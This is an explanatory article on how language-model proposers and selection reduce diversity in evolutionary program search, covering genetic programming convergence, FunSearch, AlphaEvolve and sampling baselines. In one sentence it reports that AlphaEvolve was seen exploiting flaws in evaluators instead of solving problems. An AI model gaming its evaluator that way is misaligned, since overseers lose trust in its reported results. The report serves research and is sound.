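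Some of the repetition comes from models returning the code unchanged. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that sorts edits by type. It labelled 2,711 of 3,232 model-written edits from these experiments (84%) as "No change". The exact figure is doubtful because the classifier agreed with human labels only 66% of the time. People who sorted a sample of 218 edits by hand put 129 (59%) in that category. Some answers in this category contained no code at all.

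### More varied than a list of rules

Research on mutation testing seems to suggest the opposite. In mutation testing, engineers plant small faults, called mutants, in a working program to see whether its tests detect them. Mutants are most useful when they resemble the mistakes programmers really make.

For *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 851 real Java bugs that developers had fixed, and used several tools to plant faults in the fixed code. They counted a bug as matched if at least one of a tool's mutants failed the tests that had exposed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 with the researchers' own prompt did best, matching 91.1% of the bugs. Major, a widely used tool that applies a short list of hand-written rules, matched 66.9%.

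The model's mutants were also more varied. They introduced 49 kinds of syntax element that the original code lacked, such as a new method call, while Major's introduced two. About 69% of Major's mutants differed from the original by a single element, compared with 46% of the model's.

The models may have seen many of these bugs in training, since most are old and public. The researchers therefore included 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024, after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended. GPT-4o got credit for 208 of them and Major for 138, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The number of mutants doesn't explain it either. DeepSeek-V3 generated more than Major, about 34,000 against 21,000, but PIT, another rule-based tool, generated 340,000 and got credit for only 40.1% of the bugs.

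With the researchers' prompt, 7 to 8% of the strongest models' mutants duplicated either another mutant or the original code, compared with 37% for the much smaller CodeLlama and none for Major.

These findings are consistent with the neutral chains because the baselines differ. Major can make only the changes on its list, while a language model trained on millions of programs can make many more kinds, so the model's mutations are much more varied. But the model uses a few kinds of change most of the time, whereas subtree mutation can produce anything the grammar allows without favoring particular changes. The model's mutations are therefore usually less varied than a random generator's.

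The tasks also differ. In mutation testing, the model gets a new piece of human-written code with each request, and that code supplies variety. In a neutral chain, the model gets its own last answer, so a model that does well at mutation testing could still keep returning to earlier answers.

### Why models return to the same answers

A language model learns from its training text to give common ways of writing something a higher probability than rare ones. This alone would make its answers roughly as varied as that text, but later training often makes them less varied.

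In *preference tuning*, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Zhang and others that raters tend to favor answers to which the untuned model already gave a higher probability, even among equally correct answers. This *typicality bias* is the rationale for verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers with their probabilities. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, because the raters do prefer familiar text.

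A short calculation shows how a mild taste for the familiar can have a large effect. Common tuning methods aim for

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. Suppose the raters' taste adds α × log(old probability) to the reward of every answer, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

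Suppose the library's proposer might write three equally good questions, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With an illustrative exponent of 4, tuning changes these to about 94%, 5.9% and 0.07%. The average wait for the rarest question grows from 10 proposals to about 1,400.

Raising the sampling temperature weakens this effect but may not overcome it when one option is far more likely than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models that had to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases the favorite was over a million times as likely as the alternative, a gap of more than 14 in natural log probability. A temperature of 2 halves a gap of 14 to 7, which still leaves the favorite about 1,100 times as likely.

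Some direct evidence suggests that preference tuning is the stage of training that reduces variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that models kept their variety when they learned to imitate example answers and lost it during direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning. Afterwards, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in a standard test. Specific habits can also come from the training data. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training.

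Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also describes models whose answers were more varied than the human data they were meant to match. Nobody has yet run neutral chains with the same model before and after preference tuning, the obvious test of whether that tuning causes narrowing. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning was the most varied model in the robot experiment, despite plenty of later training. This is possibly because its reasoning differs each time, so each answer starts from a different context, but Gurkan and colleagues left the cause open.

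Feeding a model's answers back to it reduces variety further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts soon fell into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. One sentence alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection". On a scale where 1 means a perfect two-step cycle, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B, which cycled relatively weakly, scored 0.60. Neither picking a different prompt at random each round nor switching between four models broke the cycle.

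That experiment probably overstates the effect for evolutionary search. In each round the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which selects for typical wording. The robot chains had no such rule and still produced cycles. Gurkan and colleagues also cite a picture experiment in which 700 chains that alternated between images and descriptions converged on just 12 visual motifs.

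Repeated mutation can erase the benefit of an unusual starting point. Suppose a typical program has an unusual child 1% of the time, and an unusual program has a typical child 20% of the time. A chain of mutations that starts with an unusual program reaches a typical one after five steps on average. In the long run, only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of the chain's programs are unusual, wherever it began. A similar effect may explain why the size of the starting program made little difference in the robot experiment. A search can counter this effect by keeping unusual programs and reusing them as parents.

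### Different models, similar answers

Different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, so switching models may add little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

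Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores make models look more alike than they are. The original study compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. The answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains with the better comparison.

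Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 older models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures make the models look more repetitive than they usually are. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and no one has measured how often people would choose it. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

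The missing human comparison matters a lot for the worry that AI will make human writing more uniform, but less for a search, which depends only on how often the proposer writes the rare answer. If a search splits its proposals evenly between two models, each proposal's chance of exposing a fault is the average of the two models' chances. For the library's date problem, pairing a model that exposes it once in 50,000 tries with one that exposes it once in 500 gives a chance of about one in 1,000. Pairing the first model with another that spells out the month just as often leaves the chance at one in 50,000.

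Results on metaphors and mottos are weak evidence about which of these cases applies to programs or attacks. The seven models in the robot experiment visited very different numbers of skeletons, but those counts don't show whether the models visited the same ones.

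## What genetic programming learned about losing diversity

Selection, which the neutral chains left out, also removes variety. When the best candidates get more children, the rest get fewer, and if a candidate has none, its unusual features may disappear from the search. Genetic programming researchers documented this loss long before anyone used a language model to mutate programs. Their operators were random, so a language model's habits can't explain the loss they saw.

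Genetic programming researchers worried mainly about *premature convergence*, in which a population collapses into near-copies before the search has explored the space properly. As Sudholt (2018) explains in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, such a population may search no better than repeatedly adjusting a single candidate, and it takes more computation to maintain.

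### How quickly one candidate takes over

Many searches choose parents by *tournament selection*. The software draws a few candidates at random, makes the best one a parent, and repeats until there are enough parents for the next generation. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how quickly selection without mutation fills a population with copies of its best member. The *takeover time* is the number of generations until all but one of the candidates are copies.

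Let N be the population size, s the number of candidates in each tournament, and Q the share of the population that are not copies of the best. A tournament produces a non-copy only if all s entrants are non-copies, which has probability Q^s. So Q becomes Q^s after one generation, and Q to the power s^t after t generations. The search starts with one copy (Q = 1 − 1/N) and takeover is complete when Q = 1/N. Solving for t gives, for large N,

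t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

With 1,000 candidates and tournaments of seven, this is (6.91 + 1.93)/1.95, or about 4.5 generations.

| Generation | Copies of the best candidate, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 290 |
| 4 | 909 |
| 5 | 1,000 |

Smaller tournaments slow this down, but even tournaments of two take only about 13 generations. Takeover needs about 6,900 generations if a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness and the 1,000 fitness values are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. It takes that long because the best candidate is only slightly fitter than the second best.

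The candidate that takes over a population is only the best one the population started with, and it may still be poor. Goldberg and Deb suggest using the takeover time to estimate how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring.

Variety also disappears when all candidates are equally good, through what biologists call *genetic drift*. If a search draws 1,000 parents at random from 1,000 equal candidates, each candidate has a (1 − 1/1000)^1000 chance of never being drawn, or about 37%. More than a third of family lines therefore end in the first generation by luck alone.

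### Losing a peak while mutation is running

Mutation does not always restore the diversity that selection removes. Sudholt surveys mathematical proofs about when it does, many of them on a problem called TwoMax. The candidates are strings of n bits, and fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best strings are therefore all zeros and all ones, and the search has to find both.

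The search in the proof applies very little selection pressure. It picks a parent at random, regardless of fitness, and flips each bit with probability 1/n. The child replaces the worst member of the population if it is at least as good. Even so, when the population is small compared with n, the search almost always finds one peak and loses the other.

Suppose the search reaches all zeros first. When that string is the parent, about 37% of its children are exact copies, because no bit flips. Each copy replaces one of the worst strings. Strings approaching all ones improve only when one of their few remaining zeros flips, so the copies usually replace them before they get there. After that, the search can't reach all ones in small steps, because it discards the worse strings in between. It has to flip all n bits at once, the same jump that had a chance of 1 in 10²⁰⁰ for a string of 100 bits.

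Although the mutation here is unbiased in the sense defined earlier and never stops, it can't recover the lost peak in any practical amount of time.

### Six ancestors out of five hundred

Real genetic programming loses variety just as dramatically. In *Analysis of genetic diversity through population history* (1999), McPhee and Hopper gave every node in the starting programs a unique label and followed the labels through 80 runs. The four test problems included fitting a formula to data and steering a simulated ant along a trail of food. Each run evolved a population of 500 programs for 50 generations, choosing parents through tournaments of ten. New programs came only from *subtree crossover*, which replaces a branch of one program with a branch from another.

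On average, only about six of the 500 starting programs contributed anything to the final population. The starting programs contained an estimated 3,128 labelled nodes, of which 24 survived, often in many copies. In one ant run, every node in every final program came from a single starting program.

The tops of the trees converged most. In 72 of the 80 runs, all 500 final programs had inherited their root from the same ancestor, which on average appeared by the 16th generation. Usually more than 60% of the final programs still shared that ancestor's top four levels, out of a maximum of ten. Changing a program's root changes the role of everything below it, so such changes rarely succeed. For the rest of the run, the search mostly rearranged small branches near the bottom.

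McPhee and Hopper suspect that drift and *hitchhiking* contribute to the loss of diversity. In hitchhiking, if a robot's program does well because it starts by checking for walls, selection copies the whole program, including any later turns that contributed nothing to the score, and those turns spread through the population too.

Most of this convergence was premature. Only 15 of the 80 runs found an optimal solution, and eight of those were on the easiest problem. Doubling the population to 1,000 helped little, raising the number of contributing ancestors from 6.4 to 9 in five trial runs on one problem.

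Without mutation, a node that disappeared could never return, so the experiment shows the loss at its most severe. In *All You Need Is Sex for Diversity*, Simões, Lourenço and Machado (2023) applied random subtree mutation at rates of 5% and 10%, with populations of 100 programs over 1,500 generations. In 168 of 180 standard runs, every program in the final population had the same function at its root. The software did not let mutation or crossover change the root, so this result shows how reliably selection and drift remove alternatives, but not how often mutation would have restored them. The programs varied more below the root, and roughly two thirds of those in the average final population were unique.

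### Variety in structure and variety in behavior

A count of unique programs can be misleading. Changing the wall-following robot's condition to `OR(IS_WALL(FORWARD), IS_WALL(FORWARD))` would make the program longer without changing how the robot moves, while changing a single word can reverse its route. *Structural diversity* is variety in how programs are written, and *behavioral diversity* is variety in what they do.

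Evolved programs tend to accumulate code that has no effect, so many different trees can behave the same way. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) describes a way to remove this code. The software runs the program on test data, records the output of every branch, and replaces large branches with the smallest ones that give the same outputs. The remaining tree is usually much smaller.

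Structural and behavioral diversity can move in opposite directions. *Diversity in Genetic Programming* (Burke, Gustafson and Kendall, 2004) compared several measures of diversity on standard test problems. Some were structural, such as overlaying two program trees and counting the nodes that differ. Others were behavioral, such as counting the distinct fitness values in the population. Programs within a population became alike in structure while their behavior stayed varied. How closely diversity tracked fitness depended on the measure and the stage of the run, so no single measure can show how well a search is going.

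*Advanced Population Diversity Measures in Genetic Programming*, an earlier study of three problems by Burke, Gustafson and colleagues, found that successful runs converged on a similar structure but kept a wide range of fitness values. This makes sense if the shared upper part of the tree is a good design and the search is still trying variations underneath it. However, the correlation doesn't prove that varied fitness causes success, because a run that is still improving will contain both old and new fitness levels. Fitness is also a crude measure of behavior, since two ants can collect the same amount of food by different routes.

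The selection rule affects whether behavioral variety survives. In *On the Effectiveness of Genetic Operations in Symbolic Regression*, Burlacu, Affenzeller and Kommenda (2021) measured how closely the outputs of evolved formulas matched. The formulas kept behaving differently under ordinary selection, but their outputs soon became almost perfectly correlated when children had to outperform their parents to survive. Simple language-model searches also often accept only improvements, because this rule needs no population management.

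### When more diversity doesn't help

A more varied population does not always improve a search. Simões and colleagues tested a method in which each program carries a second tree describing its ideal partner. A tournament selects the first parent as usual, and the second is whichever of five random candidates most closely matches the first parent's ideal. The final populations had 84 to 88% unique programs, compared with 62 to 68% under standard selection, but the best programs were not significantly better. With 30 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

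The kind of diversity also matters. In *Online Diversity Control in Symbolic Regression via a Fast Hash-based Tree Similarity Measure*, Burlacu, Affenzeller and colleagues (2019) rewarded formulas for differing from the rest of the population. One version compared only the formulas' structure, while the other also compared the numbers in them, so 2x and 3x counted as different.

They tried both versions in two search algorithms on 13 problems, with 50 runs of each combination. In an algorithm that treats accuracy and difference as separate goals, the version with numbers gave the lowest error on new data in nine of the 13 problems. The purely structural version ranked last of the eight set-ups they compared. In the standard algorithm, where similarity reduced a formula's fitness, the structural version did better than having no reward. Rewarding structural difference can therefore help, but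 it can also lead the search to test unusual formulas that aren't useful.

### Sharing, crowding, islands and restarts

Most of the classic remedies stop the current best candidate from competing with everything else at once. *Fitness sharing* does this by dividing the fitness of similar candidates among them. Gabor, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2018), in *Inheritance-Based Diversity Measures for Explicit Convergence Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, give the usual formula:

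shared fitness of x = raw fitness of x ÷ Σ sh(x, x′)

The sum runs over every candidate x′ in the population, including x itself. If the distance d between x and x′ is less than a chosen limit σ, then sh = 1 − (d/σ)^α, where α controls how quickly sh falls as d grows. Otherwise sh is zero. An exact copy of x therefore adds 1 to the sum, and a less similar candidate adds less.

Suppose a red-teaming population has nine copies of a question that exposes the library's branch mix-up, each with a raw fitness of 0.9, and one question that exposes the date problem, with a fitness of 0.6. Selection favors the branch question unless fitness is shared. Sharing divides the branch question's fitness among its nine copies, so each gets 0.9/9 = 0.1, while the date question keeps its full 0.6 and has more children than any one of those copies. The two kinds balance at six branch questions and four date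 questions, when every question has a shared fitness of 0.15.

This works only if the distance measure reflects what the questions have in common. A measure based on spelling would place "Are you open on 3/4?" close to the harmless "Are you open on 3 April?" and far from "What time do you close on 5/6?", which exposes the same fault as the first question. Gabor and colleagues warn that designing a good distance for trees or program code can be a complex engineering task in itself.

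*Deterministic crowding* needs no distance measure, at least when there is no crossover. A child competes only with its own parent and replaces that parent if it is at least as good. The population becomes a set of separate family lines, so a successful line cannot push out the others.

Sudholt surveys proofs that these methods succeed on TwoMax where some plausible alternatives fail. Banning exact duplicates fails when the population is small, because it fills up with near-copies of the first peak found, such as strings with a single one when the peak is all zeros. Allowing only one candidate per fitness value also fails. The strings 00000001 and 01111111 both score 7, so one replaces the other even though they are on opposite slopes. Keeping one candidate for each number of ones would preserve both, and archives such as MAP-Elites are based on this idea.

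Deterministic crowding usually finds both peaks. Each line is equally likely to end at either peak, so a population of μ lines finds both with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), or 99.8% for ten lines. The average number of tests needed for every line to reach a peak grows only slightly faster than the population size multiplied by the string length. In 2009, Tobias Friedrich and others proved that fitness sharing also finds both peaks quickly if the distance between two strings is measured as the difference in their number of ones.

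TwoMax is an easy test for crowding because both peaks are equally easy to reach. If only one line in 1,000 would climb to the second peak, ten lines would find it about 1% of the time. Crowding protects a discovery once a line has made it, but doesn't make a rare discovery more likely.

*Island models* divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members. A strong program on one island can't displace programs on another until it migrates, so different islands have time to settle on different roots. With too much migration, the islands act as a single population, and with none, they are separate runs. In 2010, Lässig and Sudholt proved that migration can be essential, using a problem they constructed for the purpose. Islands with well-timed migration solve it in polynomial time, while a single population and isolated islands both need exponential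 time.

The most drastic remedy is a *restart*, which discards the population and begins again. In McPhee and Hopper's experiments, seven of 60 runs on the three harder problems found an optimal solution. If every new run had a 12% chance of success, ten runs would have about a 71% chance of producing at least one success. A milder remedy adds random programs to the population. McPhee and Hopper doubted that this would change a settled root, because random programs score too badly against evolved ones to survive for long.

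### When the operator replaces less

In classical genetic programming, mutation slowly restores the diversity that selection and drift remove. A language model with a narrow prior may restore less of it, in which case the prior reinforces the convergence that selection and drift cause.

Suppose an unusual kind of program scores a little below average, so that each one has an average of 0.8 children per generation. In a population of 1,000, a random operator that turns one ordinary parent in 1,000 into the unusual kind adds about one per generation. Gains and losses balance at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 unusual programs. If a language model makes the same change only once in 50,000 tries, it adds 0.02 per generation, and the average number of unusual programs falls to 0.1, so the population usually contains none. If the model also turns a fifth of their children back into ordinary programs, each unusual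 program leaves only 0.64 unusual children, and the average drops below 0.06.

The claim that the two effects combine in this way is an inference, because none of these experiments varied both selection and the mutation operator. The genetic programming studies tested selection with random operators, and Gurkan and colleagues tested language models without selection.

Some evidence also goes against the inference. Selection quickly removes broken code, and in the 2023 experiment by Brownlee and colleagues, the language model produced nearly twice as many distinct working edits as the random statement operator, despite producing duplicates. However, passing the tests mostly means behaving like the original program, so those edits may contain few new behaviors. A direct test would run both operators on the same problem, with and without selection, and count the distinct working behaviors each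 finds.

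## What model-driven program search finds, and where its gains come from

Although language models repeat themselves, searches that use them to propose programs have made new mathematical discoveries. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) both found mathematical objects better than any on record at the time. These results are the best argument for a proposer with a strong prior. They don't show how much the evolutionary loop contributed, because a good model might have written equally good programs with enough repeated prompting alone.

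### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Both systems evolve programs that build a mathematical object, instead of changing the object directly. Suppose the problem is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four links. A classical search adds or removes one link at a time. FunSearch would use a language model to rewrite a short program, then run the program and score the network it builds.

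Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing a link, so this approach is worthwhile only if searching over programs is much more effective than searching over networks directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, suggest why it often is. The best network for this problem can be written as a short program, while the many irregular networks where a classical search gets stuck may not match any simple program. Many different programs also produce the best network, so a search can reach it in many ways.

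FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small models. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

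1. The software picks a parent from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any instructions or research papers the user has supplied.
3. A Gemini model writes an edit, as passages to find in the parent and the text that should replace them.
4. An evaluator supplied by the user runs the child and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs cost little.
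5. The database stores the child with its scores.

The program database borrows from MAP-Elites and island models. Two language models write the programs, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth (Google DeepMind, 2025).

On many of the mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search program. It receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. A single answer from the model can therefore lead to millions of tests that each take little compute. Early in a run, the winning programs tended to make large improvements to a crude object, while later winners tended to fine-tune a good one.

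AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The method taught in school uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to larger matrices, where the savings matter.

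AlphaEvolve reached this result in 15 mutations of a standard optimization program. The mutations changed how the program chose its starting values, what it penalized and how much random noise it added. A model would be very unlikely to write all these changes in one answer, so this is good evidence that the loop can accumulate improvements.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it arranged 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere. The previous record was 592.

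### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too. It usually matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it, but on some problems it did not come close. It did best when small improvements to a program produced small improvements in its score. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, for instance, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching cylinders, because it rewarded near misses.

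The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to assemble from standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

One AlphaEvolve experiment shows how much a proposer's context can matter. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, a *Nikodym set* is a set of points such that every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment, adding only the hint that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it.

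Ignoring constant factors, the hint raises the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to about a million for q = 10,201. The model could evidently write the better constructions without the hint but was unlikely to, and selection didn't compensate for that low probability.

Expert advice had a similar effect on other problems, and AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Some of that work probably goes into fixing flaws in evaluators, since Georgiev and colleagues saw the system exploit such flaws instead of solving the problem.

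The choice of model can also matter. Novikov and colleagues found that results improved as the underlying model did. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about one-fifteenth as much per input token and one-thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record but still cost less, at a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions, and a lower price can't make up for a chance of success close to zero.

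### Remembering an answer or finding one

A proposer may do well by recalling a published answer from its training data. In the Nikodym experiment, the size given as a hint came from a known construction, so the formula may have prompted the model to recall it. In another experiment, on sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction matched a published one everywhere except in a three-dimensional part of the space, although nobody had given it that paper. We can't tell from the result alone whether it recalled the construction or derived it independently.

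*Symbolic regression*, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of data, allows a cleaner test. Researchers long used famous physics equations as test problems, but a language model can often write those down without looking at the data. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and others published LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed to prevent this. Some rearrange a known equation into a less familiar form. For example, a problem might ask for the strength of gravity given a pendulum's length and period, when textbooks give the period in terms of length and gravity. Others add invented terms to known equations. The best system at the time recovered the correct equation in only 31.5% of cases.

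Current models may well score higher, but the reasoning behind the test still applies, because a search can look excellent on familiar problems and do much worse on unfamiliar ones of the same type. An engineer who needs a formula won't care whether the model remembered it, but it matters when people use past successes to predict how the search will do on an unsolved problem.

### Simple sampling against elaborate pipelines

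If the gains come mostly from the model's strong prior, sampling from it many times without evolution should do nearly as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and compared it with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* uses the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and asks for another batch.

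Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended months before Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's results. The table shows five of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
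| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Across all nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts are weak evidence, but if its elaborate pipeline had a large advantage, it would have done better than this. On the sphere problem, however, all three methods ended far below AlphaEvolve, so $20 of sampling isn't a substitute for whatever AlphaEvolve had.

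The prompts and problem formulations that people supplied before the search often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center and smaller ones at the edges. It found its best published result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. For the uncertainty inequality, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482. The original searches had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, almost 20 times as much.

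### When revising a program helps

Gideoni and colleagues compared searches at equal dollar cost. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each search 600,000 tokens per problem and counted every call, including those that produced no program. It used 40 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems with no known exact solution, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs. Each search could test its programs on five public cases, and hidden cases decided the final score.

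Some of the searches used *refinement*, in which the model rewrites its best program so far after seeing that program's scores and error messages. "Independent refinement" restarts from the problem statement every six turns. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, usually starts a new attempt from the best program found so far. Best-of-N is another name for independent sampling, and AIDE repeatedly expands the best program in a tree of drafts.

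| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| Sequential refinement, one long chain | 36 | 1458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1429 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (port) | 27 | 1402 |

OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, ran in a separate batch and scored about 200 points below independent refinement. Both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve keep an archive and show the model several old programs with each request. In ShinkaEvolve, these programs filled almost half of the prompt, so each test used more tokens. The extra tokens don't fully explain ShinkaEvolve's lower score, because with twice the tokens it tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored 108 points lower.

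The archive systems in this study are *ports*, versions that Xu and colleagues adapted themselves. The ShinkaEvolve port used one model where the original can use several, and it had to write its own starting program, which used nearly half the budget on one problem. The port's archive had room for 40 programs, but the search tested only 27, so the archive never filled and selection among stored programs had hardly begun. The port was still improving when its budget doubled, so these results are stronger evidence about short searches than about runs of thousands of programs like AlphaEvolve's. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work in which a simple pipeline performed comparably to AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

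The two studies' results on revision seem to conflict. In a smaller test on ten ALE-Bench problems, with 50 programs per method, Gideoni and colleagues found that independent sampling scored higher on average than sequential sampling. Xu and colleagues found that independent refinement scored 133 points higher than best-of-N.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies mean different things by revision. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of programs that ran, good or bad, while refinement shows it the best program and what went wrong with it. When Xu and colleagues cut the feedback to a count of valid cases and a total score, the share of partly failing programs that were fully repaired on the next turn fell from 52% to 36%, although the final scores did not clearly change. The type of problem probably matters too. A contest program often fails for a reason that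 an error message reveals, whereas a mathematical program that runs can do most of the searching itself, and a fresh one may have as good a chance as a revised one. Gideoni and colleagues did find a benefit from revision in machine-learning competitions, where programs also need debugging. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE in six of ten competitions, and independent sampling did so in two.

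The evidence for revision is also weaker outside ALE-Bench. On ten contests held after Claude's stated training cut-off, best-of-N scored slightly higher than independent refinement (75.2 against 73.2). FlashEvolve scored slightly higher than both, but the difference could be due to chance.

Archive systems did not consistently outperform independent sampling with the same resources. ShinkaEvolve did better than independent sampling on five of the nine mathematical problems and worse on two, but it did worse on eight of the ten ALE-Bench problems that Gideoni and colleagues tried. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a port of ShinkaEvolve scored slightly higher than best-of-N on a second collection of optimization problems (85.4 against 84.8) and much lower on the ten later contests (62.1 against 75.2).

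Revision can also make a search converge prematurely on a bad program. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In each of the nine, the first program it kept passed none of the public cases. Later programs that also passed none could not replace it, so FlashEvolve started every later attempt from that program and stopped after two turns. In one batch it wrote 198 programs for this problem, none of them valid. The single long chain never stopped early, and 46% of its programs were valid.

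### What changes during a run

Final scores can't show whether a search discovered a new method or only adjusted the numbers in an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program in 121 runs for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* and published the records as EvoTrace. The 100-iteration runs used four evolutionary systems and five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests.

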